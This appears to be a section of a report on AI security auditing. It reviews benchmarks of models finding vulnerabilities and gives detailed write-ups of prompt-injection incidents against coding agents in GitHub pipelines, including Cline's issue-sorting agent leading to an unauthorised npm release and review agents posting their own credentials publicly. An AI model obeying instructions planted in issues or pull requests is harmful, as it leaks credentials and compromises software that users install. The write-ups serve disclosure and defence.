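These models are also old by late 2026 standards. *VulnGym* (2026) tested three newer and much larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, in agents that could search a whole project. On its hard cases, none scored above 23% on any measure. Yohn and colleagues give good reason not to replace Bandit with a small model and a single prompt, but their study doesn't show how a better model in a better agent would perform.

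### Agreement among models

Mistakes in a vulnerability report can survive review by many models. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, mostly running Claude models, examined the cryptography library OpenSSL and endorsed a flaw that did not exist. The paper's detailed account describes ten dedicated reviewers, including one with a stronger model, who unanimously confirmed the flaw.

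The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, in which a program's responses reveal whether altered messages decrypted to correctly formatted data. An attacker can use enough of these responses to recover a secret. The reviewers had all assumed that correct formatting meant the program had recovered the real key. But with an altered message, the program would recover a wrong key and then fail in the same way as it did for bad formatting. Another agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys gave identical results, so an attacker could learn nothing from them.

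Agreement among ten reviewers would be strong evidence if their mistakes were independent. If each had a 30% chance of accepting a false report, all ten would accept it about six times in a million. But if they all make the same wrong assumption, ten reviewers are hardly better than one. Agarwal cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

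Agarwal's method tries to make the reviewers less alike, and then tests what they conclude:

- Several agents search different parts of the code, and each must argue against its own findings before reporting them.
- In stage A, one agent argues that a finding is real and two try to refute it. The two see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't influence them.
- Stage B repeats this with two agents in favour and three against, including a stronger model. Some see the earlier analysis and others do not.
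- Stage C runs a practical test and reconsiders the severity.
- In stage D, a model from a different family reviews whatever is left.

Over 31 days and seven targets, the process rejected about 135 of 171 candidates (79%). Stage A removed 63% of them, and stage B removed 42% of the rest. At those rates, the two stages account for almost all 135 rejections, yet Agarwal attributes about five more to stage D. The figures for each stage are rough because Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards. The campaign produced four CVEs for about $250 in subscription fees, not counting Agarwal's own work.

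The 79% measures neither precision nor recall, because nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were real. At least one was, which shows that the agents' unanimous rejections, like their unanimous approvals, could be wrong. They had all rejected a flaw in the image library lcms2 because an attacker seemed to need a 174-megabyte file to trigger it. Agarwal overruled them, another agent found a way to trigger it with a 4.8-kilobyte file, and the flaw was assigned a CVE.

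A practical test is better evidence than either, but only if it measures the right thing. In Agarwal's work on the wolfSSL library, one test appeared to confirm a leak but had detected only its own calculation.

### Newer models and different definitions of a hit

The models in these studies are several generations old. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the late-2026 releases Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5. Each model reviewed 265 real changes that had introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of the changes, the researchers confirmed the flaw by running an input that triggered it after the change but not before.

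Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Even the best late-2026 models, the four named above, each missed about a quarter of the vulnerabilities, with no statistically clear winner among them. All eight models missed the same 23. The study gives no precision figure because a report that did not match the known vulnerability might have described another real one.

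Yang and colleagues gave credit only if the model correctly explained the cause of the vulnerability. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported something in the right file but given a different explanation. These would have counted as successes if any report in the right file were enough. Opus 5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which raises the same concern as Codex's labels, but an older Claude model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts.

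Scores can depend just as much on how precisely an auditor must locate a vulnerability. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI auditors on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. OpenAI's Codex Security, running GPT-5.6 Sol, was credited with finding 80 when it only had to name the right file, 34 when its line numbers had to be within two lines, and two when they had to be exact. A maintainer could probably still use many of the reports that failed the two-line rule, since they typically pointed just above the dangerous line.

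Under that rule, Claude Code with Opus 5 found 85 of the 108, and the traditional analyser Snyk Code found 89. Together they found 101. All of the researchers work for Snyk, and they planted some of the flaws with the help of AI models, including GPT-5.6. The benefit of using both kinds of tool is still more convincing than Snyk Code's narrow lead, which could easily be chance. Snyk Code scanned all the applications in eight minutes, while the AI tools scored by the same rule took 2.4 to 8.9 hours.

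Opus 5 did far worse in *PROBE* (2026), which compared its reports with 755 bugs of all kinds that maintainers had fixed in five projects. Its recall was 21.2% and its precision 10.0%, and the run cost $353. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well for $130, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reached 15.5% recall for $11. The same model can therefore find about 79% of one set of flaws and 21% of another. Some of the unmatched reports in *PROBE* may describe real bugs that maintainers had not found or fixed, so the low precision does not mean that nine in ten reports were wrong.

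*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), which mainly studied how misleading descriptions of code bias AI reviewers, checked some of these unmatched reports. On average, 25% of the alarms on supposedly fixed files described other genuine bugs. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 57.5%. Conversely, a model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of vulnerable and patched code, and fewer than 30% of the responses reasoned correctly about both versions.

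Whether an unreported flaw counts as a miss also depends on the tool's instructions. Claude Code's built-in security review is instructed to ignore one class of vulnerability and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. Tal and colleagues found that it caught nine of the 20 flaws in those classes, but 16 when they replaced the built-in instructions with their own. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) concludes that a recall figure can't be applied to another setting without its false-positive rate and the rules behind it.

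### Test conditions and real projects

About half of the programs in the OWASP Benchmark are vulnerable, which makes a filter look more precise than it would be in practice. At the rates Xiong and Zhang measured, about 93% of the alarms left after filtering would be real. In the invented program from the start of this report, with 50 vulnerable functions among 10,000, the same rates would give 39 real alarms and about 627 false ones, so about 6% of the alarms would be real.

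Leaked answers can also inflate a score. If a vulnerability or its fix appeared in a model's training data, the model may recognise the flaw without finding it independently. *SWE-Test* (2026) cites an analysis in which a frontier model showed signs of leaked solutions on about 14% of an older set of hacking exercises. Xiong and Zhang gave their models only the names of the OWASP test programs, and the models could not guess the answers better than chance. The researchers also chose the C and C++ projects because the fixes came 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the good result on those projects is unlikely to come from memory.

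*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) kept the answers hidden and tested whether AI could find 132 flaws in business logic, where a program allows something its rules should forbid, such as one customer changing another's order. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found about 23%. The AI Cyber Challenge hardly tested such flaws. The low score may partly reflect the limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, which a company checking its own software could easily exceed.

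Benchmarks often leave out the step that removes the most false reports in practice, which is confirming each bug with a working test. *VulnGym*'s agents could read and search files but not run the code, whereas Mozilla's system had to produce a working test for each Firefox bug. A study without this step may correctly measure how well a model reads code but overstate how many false reports would reach the maintainers of a project that uses such tests.

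Many studies also run each tool only once, although results can vary between runs. *Antaeus* (2026) repeated its search for 35 logic flaws three times. On average, ordinary coding agents reported a flaw they had found in fewer than 60% of the runs, while a more structured system did so in over 85%. A project that scans its code once with an ordinary agent may miss flaws that the same agent would report in another run.

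## Cline: an issue-sorting agent and an unauthorised software release

A pipeline agent can make a project less safe just by running, whereas an AI auditor that misses a flaw leaves a program no less safe than before. The makers of Cline found out about this risk from agents in early 2026. Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that programmers add to editors such as Microsoft's VS Code, and it had recently passed five million installations. Its command-line version on npm had about 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). In February, an unknown person published a release of the command-line version in Cline's name.

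### Fifty days with an open door

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to their GitHub pipeline to sort and answer new issues. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and could run programs on the pipeline's machine. It responded to anyone with a GitHub account, and the title of each new issue was included in its prompt, so a stranger could write part of the model's prompt by opening an issue.

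The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days. On 1 January 2026, he reported it through GitHub's private reporting form and by email to Cline's security address. He then emailed a developer on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and wrote to the security address again on 7 February. According to Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, he received only a ticket number in response.

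Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The fix had always been easy, since it only meant giving up a convenience. By then the agent had been running for 50 days, and Cline knew, or could have known, about the problem for 39 of them.

Somebody else had apparently attacked the project in the meantime. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the events from a public archive of GitHub activity, with help from an AI investigation tool. On 28 January, an account with a name very like that of GitHub's automation service opened an issue on the real Cline project, with a title closely copied from one of Khan's tests. Within about five minutes the account had closed the issue and renamed it "user error", and over the next few days it opened and closed several more. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's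 nightly release job failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as a likely sign that someone had used a research tool he had published to tamper with it.

Khan had run his tests on a public copy of the project. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably learned of the weakness by watching Khan's activity on GitHub, and the copied wording supports this. Although Khan reported the weakness privately, anyone could read the tests behind his report.

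### The release of 17 February

The day after Khan went public, he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for publishing Cline on npm and on OpenVSX, a store for editor extensions. Khan forwarded the email to Cline. The company replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, and that it had compared every release since 21 December with the project's code and found nothing unauthorised. That comparison could show that no stolen credential had been used, but it could not rule out a theft.

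At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a still-valid npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) compared it with the previous version and found only a new version number and one added line, which installed another program. The Cline program itself was unchanged, and the editor extensions were unaffected. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as unsafe to use at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

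The added program was OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Updating Cline did not remove it, so users had to uninstall it separately.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Cline normally has about 90,000 downloads a week, or 4,300 in eight hours, so the release seems to have drawn only the tool's usual traffic. Some of those downloads would have come from automated systems, and nobody has published a count of the people affected. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

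Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the release was. Likhith of StepSecurity described OpenClaw as a persistent foothold for an attacker, because its background service keeps running after a restart and can reach passwords and keys. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the overall impact low, since OpenClaw is not malicious and the release did not set up or start that service. Plate's assessment fits this release better. Likhith also mentioned a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected older versions and the release fetched the newest one.

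Cline's advisory rated the severity as low, but Bargury objected that "this is as high as it gets". The low rating describes what the release did to its users, but whoever published it could just as easily have added a program that stole passwords from every machine that installed it, and Cline's defences would not have stopped them.

StepSecurity's outside monitoring system flagged the release after 14 minutes because a user account had published it by hand and it lacked provenance, a signed record of which code and pipeline job a package came from. SafeDep's tool, which uses a language model to examine packages, also flagged the added line. But npm kept offering the release for more than seven hours after StepSecurity's alert, so only people who used such tools benefited from the early detection.

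StepSecurity also sells a check that holds back new package versions for two days by default. The check would have kept this release out, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

### How the agent endangered credentials it did not hold

Cline had given the agent little access to the project. The agent's GitHub token could read the code and edit issues, and the only other secret in its job was the Claude API key. The publishing credentials belonged to a separate job, which built and published a test version every night. Willison (2026) notes in *Clinejection* that this separation should have limited the damage from a prompt injection.

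However, the two jobs shared a cache. An attacker who tricked the agent into running a program could use that program to tamper with the cached files. The nightly job would then load and run those files while it held the publishing credentials.

| | Issue-sorting agent | Nightly release job |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | Any new issue | A schedule |
| Text from strangers | Yes | No |
| Could run programs | Yes | Yes |
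| Publishing credentials | None | npm and two extension stores |
| Shared cache | Could write to it | Loaded files from it |

The link was easy to overlook because, as Khan explains, any job on a project's main branch could write to the cache at the time, even if its workflow file didn't mention the cache. A maintainer who read the agent's file carefully would have found limited permissions, no publishing credentials and no reference to shared storage.

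In November 2025, GitHub had changed how it managed full caches, which by Khan's account cut the time needed for this kind of tampering from a day to minutes. GitHub restricted the cache in June 2026, so an agent like Cline's should now be able to read the shared files but not change them.

Cline's job for publishing finished releases loaded nothing from the cache and needed a maintainer's approval. These were sensible precautions, but they didn't help because the nightly credentials could publish finished releases too. The two extension stores issue credentials per publisher rather than per extension, and Cline published both its nightly and finished extensions under one identity. On npm, both versions of the command-line tool used the same package name. Anyone who stole the nightly token could therefore publish directly to npm, bypassing the pipeline and its approval step.

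Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name, with credentials that work only for that name. Theft of those credentials would then affect only the much smaller group of people who had chosen to try unfinished software.

### What remains unproven about the theft

Cline has confirmed that its set-up allowed such an attack and that an outsider used one of its npm tokens to publish version 2.3.0. The explanation of how the outsider got the token is an inference.

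Khan demonstrated only the first step. He tested it on his own copy of the project with his own Anthropic account, not on Cline's repository. The agent ran his test program in every attempt, but he does not say how many attempts he made. For the step from the agent to the release job, he relied on a technique that had worked in his reports on other projects.

The circumstantial evidence is strong. A stranger tried Khan's method on the real project, the release job then failed in a way that suggested tampering, and a week later someone claimed to have working credentials. But nobody has published a record of the token leaving Cline's pipeline, and SafeDep says the exact method of theft is unconfirmed. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes only what an attacker "could" have done. Bargury could not recover the program the attacker tried to run because the attacker had deleted it.

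No public evidence directly connects the account that opened the issue in January with the anonymous email or the release. One person may have done all three, or the token may have passed to someone else during those 20 days. The Hacker News described the theft through the agent and wrote that "this is exactly what happened", which overstates the evidence. The agent is still by far the most likely route, because the dates fit and no published account offers another explanation.

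The attacker's motive is even less certain. Bargury suspects a bounty hunter who wanted to prove a point. A day earlier, the same account had targeted a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for people to attack. The choice of a harmless program also suggests a demonstration. However, a demonstration does not normally involve installing software on thousands of strangers' machines, and the attacker has not come forward.

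### The token that Cline thought it had deleted

When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, the team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which listed none, so the replacement appeared to have succeeded.

Checking a list was reasonable, but it was a weak test. The team could have had a pipeline job try the old token to see whether npm rejected it. It also had reason to check again on 10 February, when Khan passed on the claim that the credentials still worked. Cline later conceded to Khan that it "should have investigated that more carefully".

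Replacing the token correctly would have prevented the release of 17 February, but it would not have removed the earlier danger. If the attacker took the token around the end of January, as the failed jobs suggest, they had at least several days to publish whatever they liked before Cline took any action, and it was lucky for Cline's users that they waited.

Accounts differ on whether Cline was already using trusted publishing, npm's replacement for tokens like this one. Likhith found that all earlier legitimate releases of the tool had used it. Both SafeDep and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describe it as a change Cline made after the attack. Perhaps Cline had adopted it for some releases and kept a token for others. Either way, npm still accepted the token. Plate advises disabling token publishing when turning on trusted publishing, because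 the new system gives little protection while the old one still works.

The unanswered reports mattered more than the failed replacement. Khan had contacted Cline three times by 18 January, ten days before the first known attack on the project. If Cline had acted on those messages, it would have removed the agent before the attack. Cline called its response time "unacceptable" and promised to handle security reports faster, but did not explain in its replies to Khan how it had missed the messages. curl's experience shows how invented reports can bury real ones, though there is no evidence that this happened at Cline.

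### How much of the harm was due to AI

Most of what went wrong at Cline could have gone wrong in a pipeline without AI. Jobs with very different levels of trust shared files, a credential meant for test versions could publish finished ones, and the company didn't answer security reports and deleted the wrong token. Khan writes that none of the individual techniques was new.

The agent gave outsiders a new way into the pipeline. Khan notes that an outsider who wanted to run a program in a project's pipeline previously had to get code into it, take over a maintainer's account or exploit a badly configured job. GitHub's approval rules for strangers' code did not cover the text of an issue, because that text could not start programs in an ordinary pipeline. Cline's agent, however, could start programs in response to it.

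Attackers have also compromised pipelines without misleading an AI system. Snyk compares the Cline case with one such attack in December 2024 on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The attackers exploited a badly configured job to tamper with the build and publish malicious packages. GitHub lists several incidents from the following year or so as evidence that attackers now target pipelines themselves. The account that attacked Cline had used an ordinary scripting flaw against New Relic's test project the day before, so the attacker seems to have treated an easily misled agent as one more kind of pipeline flaw.

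Removing either the agent or any one of several ordinary faults would have prevented the release, so dividing the blame by percentage would make little sense. A misled agent in an otherwise sound pipeline could still have leaked Cline's Anthropic key and cluttered its public issues. Without the agent, the ordinary faults would have done no harm until an attacker found another way in, but then they would have been just as damaging.

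The ordinary faults have dependable fixes. A project can separate its credentials or stop its release jobs from using a cache, and either change will work against every attacker. There is no equally dependable way to stop a model from following instructions in the text it reads. Claude Opus 4.5, a recent model in December 2025, followed Khan's instructions in every test. Newer models may resist better, but a project that leaves its publishing credentials within an agent's reach is relying on the model never following such instructions. Cline seems to have drawn this conclusion. It removed its agents, took the cache out of the jobs that handle release credentials, and told Khan that any future agent would have stricter limits on its access.

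### The same weakness in other projects

The risk was public before Cline added the agent. Earlier in December 2025, the security company Aikido had published research on AI agents in pipelines on GitHub and its competitor GitLab. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had pipelines in which text from outsiders could mislead an agent with powerful access. The affected set-ups used AI products from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

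Anthropic's component, which Cline used, responds by default only to people with permission to change the project's code. Daelman warned that switching this limit off was "extremely dangerous", and Cline's agent ran with it off. Maintainers have a reason to switch it off, because an issue-sorting agent is of little use if it ignores the people who open most issues, so the default will not protect many projects that use such agents.

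Daelman's most detailed example came from Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line AI assistant. Its issue-sorting agent was in some ways the reverse of Cline's. Google had limited it to a few approved actions, but its job held credentials for the Gemini model, Google's cloud service and GitHub. The agent could edit issues, which anyone can read, so a misled agent could publish the credentials there. Daelman demonstrated this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed it within four days of the report.

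Cline's agent had almost unrestricted tools but almost no credentials, while Google's had many credentials but very few tools, and both setups were unsafe. Limiting an agent's tools therefore helps only if none of the remaining tools can send out information the agent can access. Limiting its credentials helps only if the agent cannot reach a job that has more of them.

Snyk advises projects never to insert strangers' text directly into an agent's prompt. That is worth doing, but it would not have been enough for Cline, because an agent that sorts issues has to read them however the text arrives. In Aikido's tests of Anthropic's component with the limit off, attacks nearly always extracted a GitHub token, even when the agent fetched the outsider's text itself instead of receiving it in the prompt.

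Aikido's research doesn't show how common the weakness was. Daelman doesn't say how many pipelines Aikido examined, and says that only some had a confirmed route for an attack, while others were open only to people who already had some access. Aikido also sells a product that detects the problem, although it released its detection rules for free. Its most important finding here is that large companies with security teams had made much the same mistake as a start-up.

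The problem remained in November 2026, when Worty and Madder (2026) reported in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that text in a public issue could mislead the agent that labelled issues for OpenAI's Codex project, and that this could put the project's npm releases at risk. The researchers, who work for the security company Depi, say they gained control over publishing the real package. Antipov (2026) is more cautious in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, writing that Depi worked in its own test environment, with a less restrictive setting than OpenAI's, and that there is no evidence that anyone published a malicious version.

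OpenAI corrected the configuration and paid an initial reward of $1,000, but the final assessment was still open in mid-November. It also replaced the agent with a plain request to a model that has no tools for running commands. The model can still label the project's issues, but a stranger who misleads it can no longer use it to run commands.

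## Security-review agents that leaked credentials

An agent that reviews pull requests for vulnerabilities has to read text that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review does this in GitHub pipelines, and the security engineer Aonan Guan found that a pull request's title could make the agent publish its own credentials. Working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan then got similar results with Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

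Guan published the findings on 15 April 2026 as *Comment and Control*. The title plays on "command and control", the usual term for the channel through which attackers direct machines they have taken over. These attacks needed no outside server, because the attacker's text entered and the credentials left through the project's GitHub page.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot agent |
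|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find vulnerabilities in pull requests | Routine work on issues | Write code for issues assigned to it |
| Text that misled it | Pull request title | Issue title and comments | Issue text, partly hidden from people |
| What started it | A pull request | An issue or comment | A person assigning the issue |
| Credentials exposed | Anthropic key and GitHub token | Gemini key | Four, including GitHub and Copilot tokens |
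| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

### A reviewer that published its own keys

Claude Code Security Review is both an AI auditor and a pipeline agent. It examines the files changed in a pull request, filters out findings likely to be false or unimportant, and posts the rest as comments. Anthropic introduced it to catch vulnerabilities before they reach production. It looks for flaws such as injection attacks and exposed secrets.

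The tool inserted the pull request's title, which a stranger can write, directly into the model's prompt. It also let the model run any program from the command line, and those programs could obtain the job's credentials. In Guan's demonstration, the agent followed instructions in the title, collected the Anthropic key and the job's GitHub token, and posted them in a comment as a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which maintainers rarely read.

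Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. The damage would have depended on which other credentials the project gave the job. The sample set-up in the tool's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, uses a short-lived GitHub token that can only read code and write to pull requests. The Anthropic key is worth more to a thief, who can use it to run models at the owner's expense until someone revokes it. A project that had also given the job a publishing credential could have lost control of its releases.

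### The Gemini and Copilot agents

Gemini CLI Action put the title, body and comments of an issue into its prompt. Researchers got it to post its Gemini API key as a public comment.

The Copilot agent writes code for an issue and opens a pull request. It starts only when somebody assigns it an issue, so that person has a chance to notice something wrong. In the researchers' test, the person would have seen only a harmless request, because GitHub's page did not display the rest of the text. The agent read the full text and included the credentials in its pull request. GitHub had given this agent three layers of runtime protection that the other two agents lacked, but those layers did not prevent the leak.

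Guan calls this the first public demonstration of one prompt-injection pattern across three major agents. That claim is doubtful, since CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* had already covered Aikido's research on products from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Guan had reported the Claude flaw to Anthropic in October 2025, before Aikido published, but made it public only in April. Guan's disclosure provided new evidence about a tool built for security work and an agent whose maker had added defences against credential theft.

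### Which projects were exposed

Anthropic's sample set-up uses the ordinary trigger, so GitHub would by default have withheld the Anthropic key from a job on a pull request from a stranger's fork. Without the key, the agent could not have called the model and so could not have leaked anything.

The projects at risk from strangers were those using the trigger that gives the project's secrets to jobs run on outsiders' pull requests. Maintainers had an obvious reason to choose it, since the reviewer could not otherwise run on those pull requests. Guan says such projects exist but gives no count. Collaborators' pull requests receive secrets under the ordinary trigger, but collaborators can usually get those secrets anyway by editing the pipeline.

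The rule about forks does not cover issues. A job that starts when somebody opens an issue can use the project's secrets, so a project that let Gemini CLI Action respond to strangers' issues was exposed even with an ordinary trigger. A project using Copilot was at risk only if a maintainer had assigned the agent an issue written by an outsider. Guan advises projects to check for hidden text in issues they have already assigned.

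The published demonstration of the Claude attack uses a test repository, and Guan reports no theft from a real project. The findings therefore show that the products could leak credentials, but not how many projects were vulnerable or whether anyone had attacked them.

### Who is responsible for untrusted text

Anthropic's documentation warns that the reviewer is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that projects should use it only on trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that makes outside contributors wait for a maintainer's approval before any job runs. According to VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* (2026), Anthropic holds that users who choose to run the tool on outsiders' pull requests accept the extra risk.

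This position is reasonable for a team that reviews its own members' code, where most vulnerabilities are honest mistakes. It is much less satisfactory for an open-source project, which most needs a security review when the author is a stranger. The approval step also leaves part of the review to the maintainer, who has to check the pull request for text aimed at the agent before the agent can review it.

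Anthropic updated the security section of its documentation in response to Guan's report, so people who had installed the tool earlier may never have read the warning.

### Small payments and narrow repairs

Anthropic paid $100 for a vulnerability with a severity score of 9.4. Curl's bounty program used to pay more than ten times as much on average for a confirmed vulnerability, and most of those were far less serious. GitHub first closed the report without paying, saying that it could not reproduce the problem and already knew about it. Guan then showed from the product's code that GitHub had designed the agent to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but still described the problem as a known design limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict.

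Anthropic blocked the one program that the demonstration had used to read the credentials. Google added warnings to its agent's prompt but left the agent with the same tools, according to Guan's comments in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

Neither change removes the cause. A list of forbidden programs has to include every program that could reveal a secret, and Guan pointed out that Anthropic's list did not. Google's written warnings cannot be relied on to prevent leaks either. Guan recommends an allowlist, which permits only the few tools the task requires. Guan did not attempt a full attack after Anthropic's change, so the claim that one would still work is an inference, though a well-founded one.

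### Fixes without an advisory

Anthropic paid the bounty in November 2025, five months before Guan's post. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE by then. Programs that check software for known vulnerabilities had nothing to flag, because they rely on such records.

Whether users received the November change depended on how they had installed the tool. Anthropic's sample set-up always fetches the latest version, so projects that copied it would have received the change automatically. Other projects pin the tool to a specific version, a common precaution against tampered updates. They would have kept the old code, with no notice telling them to replace it.

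Users on the latest version were also at risk if they ran the tool on strangers' pull requests with secrets available, because the change had blocked only one program. Users most needed a clear warning that this configuration was dangerous, which Anthropic could have published in November without revealing the details of the attack.

The Next Web attributes the companies' silence partly to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents. A CVE normally identifies the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. When the flaw is that a model may follow instructions in the text it reads, no version fully fixes it. That explains why a CVE would have been awkward, but it does not justify publishing no advisory, because the companies had accepted the reports and paid for them, and a stolen token does the same damage whether the thief used a prompt or an ordinary software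 bug.

### A permission check that accepted any bot

Anthropic also offers a more general agent, Claude Code GitHub Actions, which can review code, sort issues and write changes. Before its unauthorised release, Cline used this agent. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found the agent in more than 12,000 public workflows, compared with just over 1,000 for Gemini CLI Action.

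*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a gap in the agent's default rule of responding only to people with write access. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the permission check accepted every GitHub App, a type of automated account, presumably because a project's administrators normally install such apps themselves. But anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue on a public project that has never installed it. One of the agent's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a human, but the other did not, so a stranger could send text to an agent whose owners believed it would respond only to collaborators.

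The consequences could have been much worse than a leaked model key. By default, the agent could change a project's code and its pipeline. Anthropic also used the agent on the repository that holds the agent's own code, so an attacker could have altered the agent and distributed the altered version to other projects. RyotaK writes that every project using it would have been compromised, but projects that had pinned the agent to a specific version would not have received the altered code. Pinning also leaves a project with the old version's flaws.

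RyotaK reported the problem on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days. The company rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for ways around its later fixes. In total, RyotaK received 48 times as much as Guan, although Guan's findings had a higher rating. One likely reason is that RyotaK had bypassed a rule that Anthropic had committed to enforcing, whereas Anthropic said it had never designed the security reviewer to withstand prompt injection.

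### The example that many projects copied

The day after that fix, RyotaK reported a second problem, this time in an example that Anthropic supplied for sorting issues. The example allowed anyone to start the agent. In its documentation, Anthropic called this setting a "significant security risk" but accepted it for jobs with very limited permissions, such as issue labelling.

RyotaK found that even the labelling job had too much access. It held the project's Anthropic key and could edit issues written by people whom other agents were set up to trust. It also posted a summary of its work on a public page, so a misled agent could leak secrets there without any special tool. Many projects had copied the working example, which probably influenced them more than the warning in the documentation did. RyotaK notes that somebody exploited a similar set-up at Cline a month after the report.

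Anthropic spent February to April on repairs, while RyotaK kept finding ways around them. The company turned off the public summary by default and made the agent ignore text edited after the job was triggered. It also kept credentials out of the programs the agent starts. By June, RyotaK had reported about 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. He still advises projects not to let strangers start the agent, even when its permissions seem harmless.

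In June, Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, described how a misled agent could use its file-reading tool to reach sensitive files on the pipeline's machine. Sood, in *Claude Code Action Bug*, reported a flaw in the timing of a later version's checks. The agent checked that the person who triggered it had write access, and it ignored comments added after the trigger, but the two checks referred to different events. Someone who could label issues but not change code could use this mismatch to get text to the agent. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5. The check on late comments resembles the protection Anthropic added after RyotaK's report, so that repair seems to have been sound in principle but incomplete.

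### The flaws that received CVEs

In August 2026, the security company Novee presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat conference. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found them in the companies' own repositories, which ran default configurations, and that a single issue from a stranger could start an attack. All three companies released mitigations. SC Media reports similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. This is few compared with the 12,000 workflows that use Anthropic's agent, but it is not an estimate of how many are unsafe.

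Two of the flaws had received CVEs in June, about six weeks before the talk, so users had time to update. Both products failed to enforce limits the user had set.

CVE-2026-54316 is a flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, including the pages that outsiders control. The agent could therefore contact any page there without asking, even if the user's list of permitted tools should have prevented it. An attacker who had misled the agent could use these requests to get information out. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), rates the flaw 6.0 and lists 2.1.163 as the first safe version. It includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which knew of no exploitation on the day the record appeared. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* credits Novee with reporting the flaw and dates Anthropic's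 own advisory to 13 June, ten days before the CVE.

Google published its advisory on Gemini CLI, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. The advisory credits Novee and Pillar Security and describes two faults. When Gemini CLI ran in a pipeline, it automatically accepted settings from the project folder, which could contain files from an outsider's pull request. When set to approve the agent's actions automatically, it also ignored the details of the user's list of permitted commands, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed every command.

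The first fault, the only one the later CVE describes, could let an attacker run code without misleading the model. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the CVE to 24 June, two months after the advisory. INCIBE gives a score of 10.0 on the newer version of the standard severity scale and 7.8 on the older one, while Google's advisory gives 10.0 on the older one. Because scores for the same product can differ this much, small differences, such as that between the 7.8 and 7.5 for Anthropic's agent, may not mean much.

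Guan recommends limiting the tools an agent may use, but neither product fully applied the list of permitted tools, so a maintainer who wrote a short, sensible one could still have been exposed. Limiting a token's permissions is more dependable because GitHub enforces them outside the agent.

### What companies now disclose

These advisories were a clear improvement on the silence of the previous autumn. They identified the affected versions, and Google's also explained that updating was not enough. Projects that run Gemini CLI in a pipeline must decide whether their input is trusted and, if it is not, follow Google's advice on hardening the job. Google warned that some jobs would stop working after the update and that others might fail silently. Google's action fetches the latest version of Gemini CLI by default, but projects that had pinned an older version needed to change it themselves.

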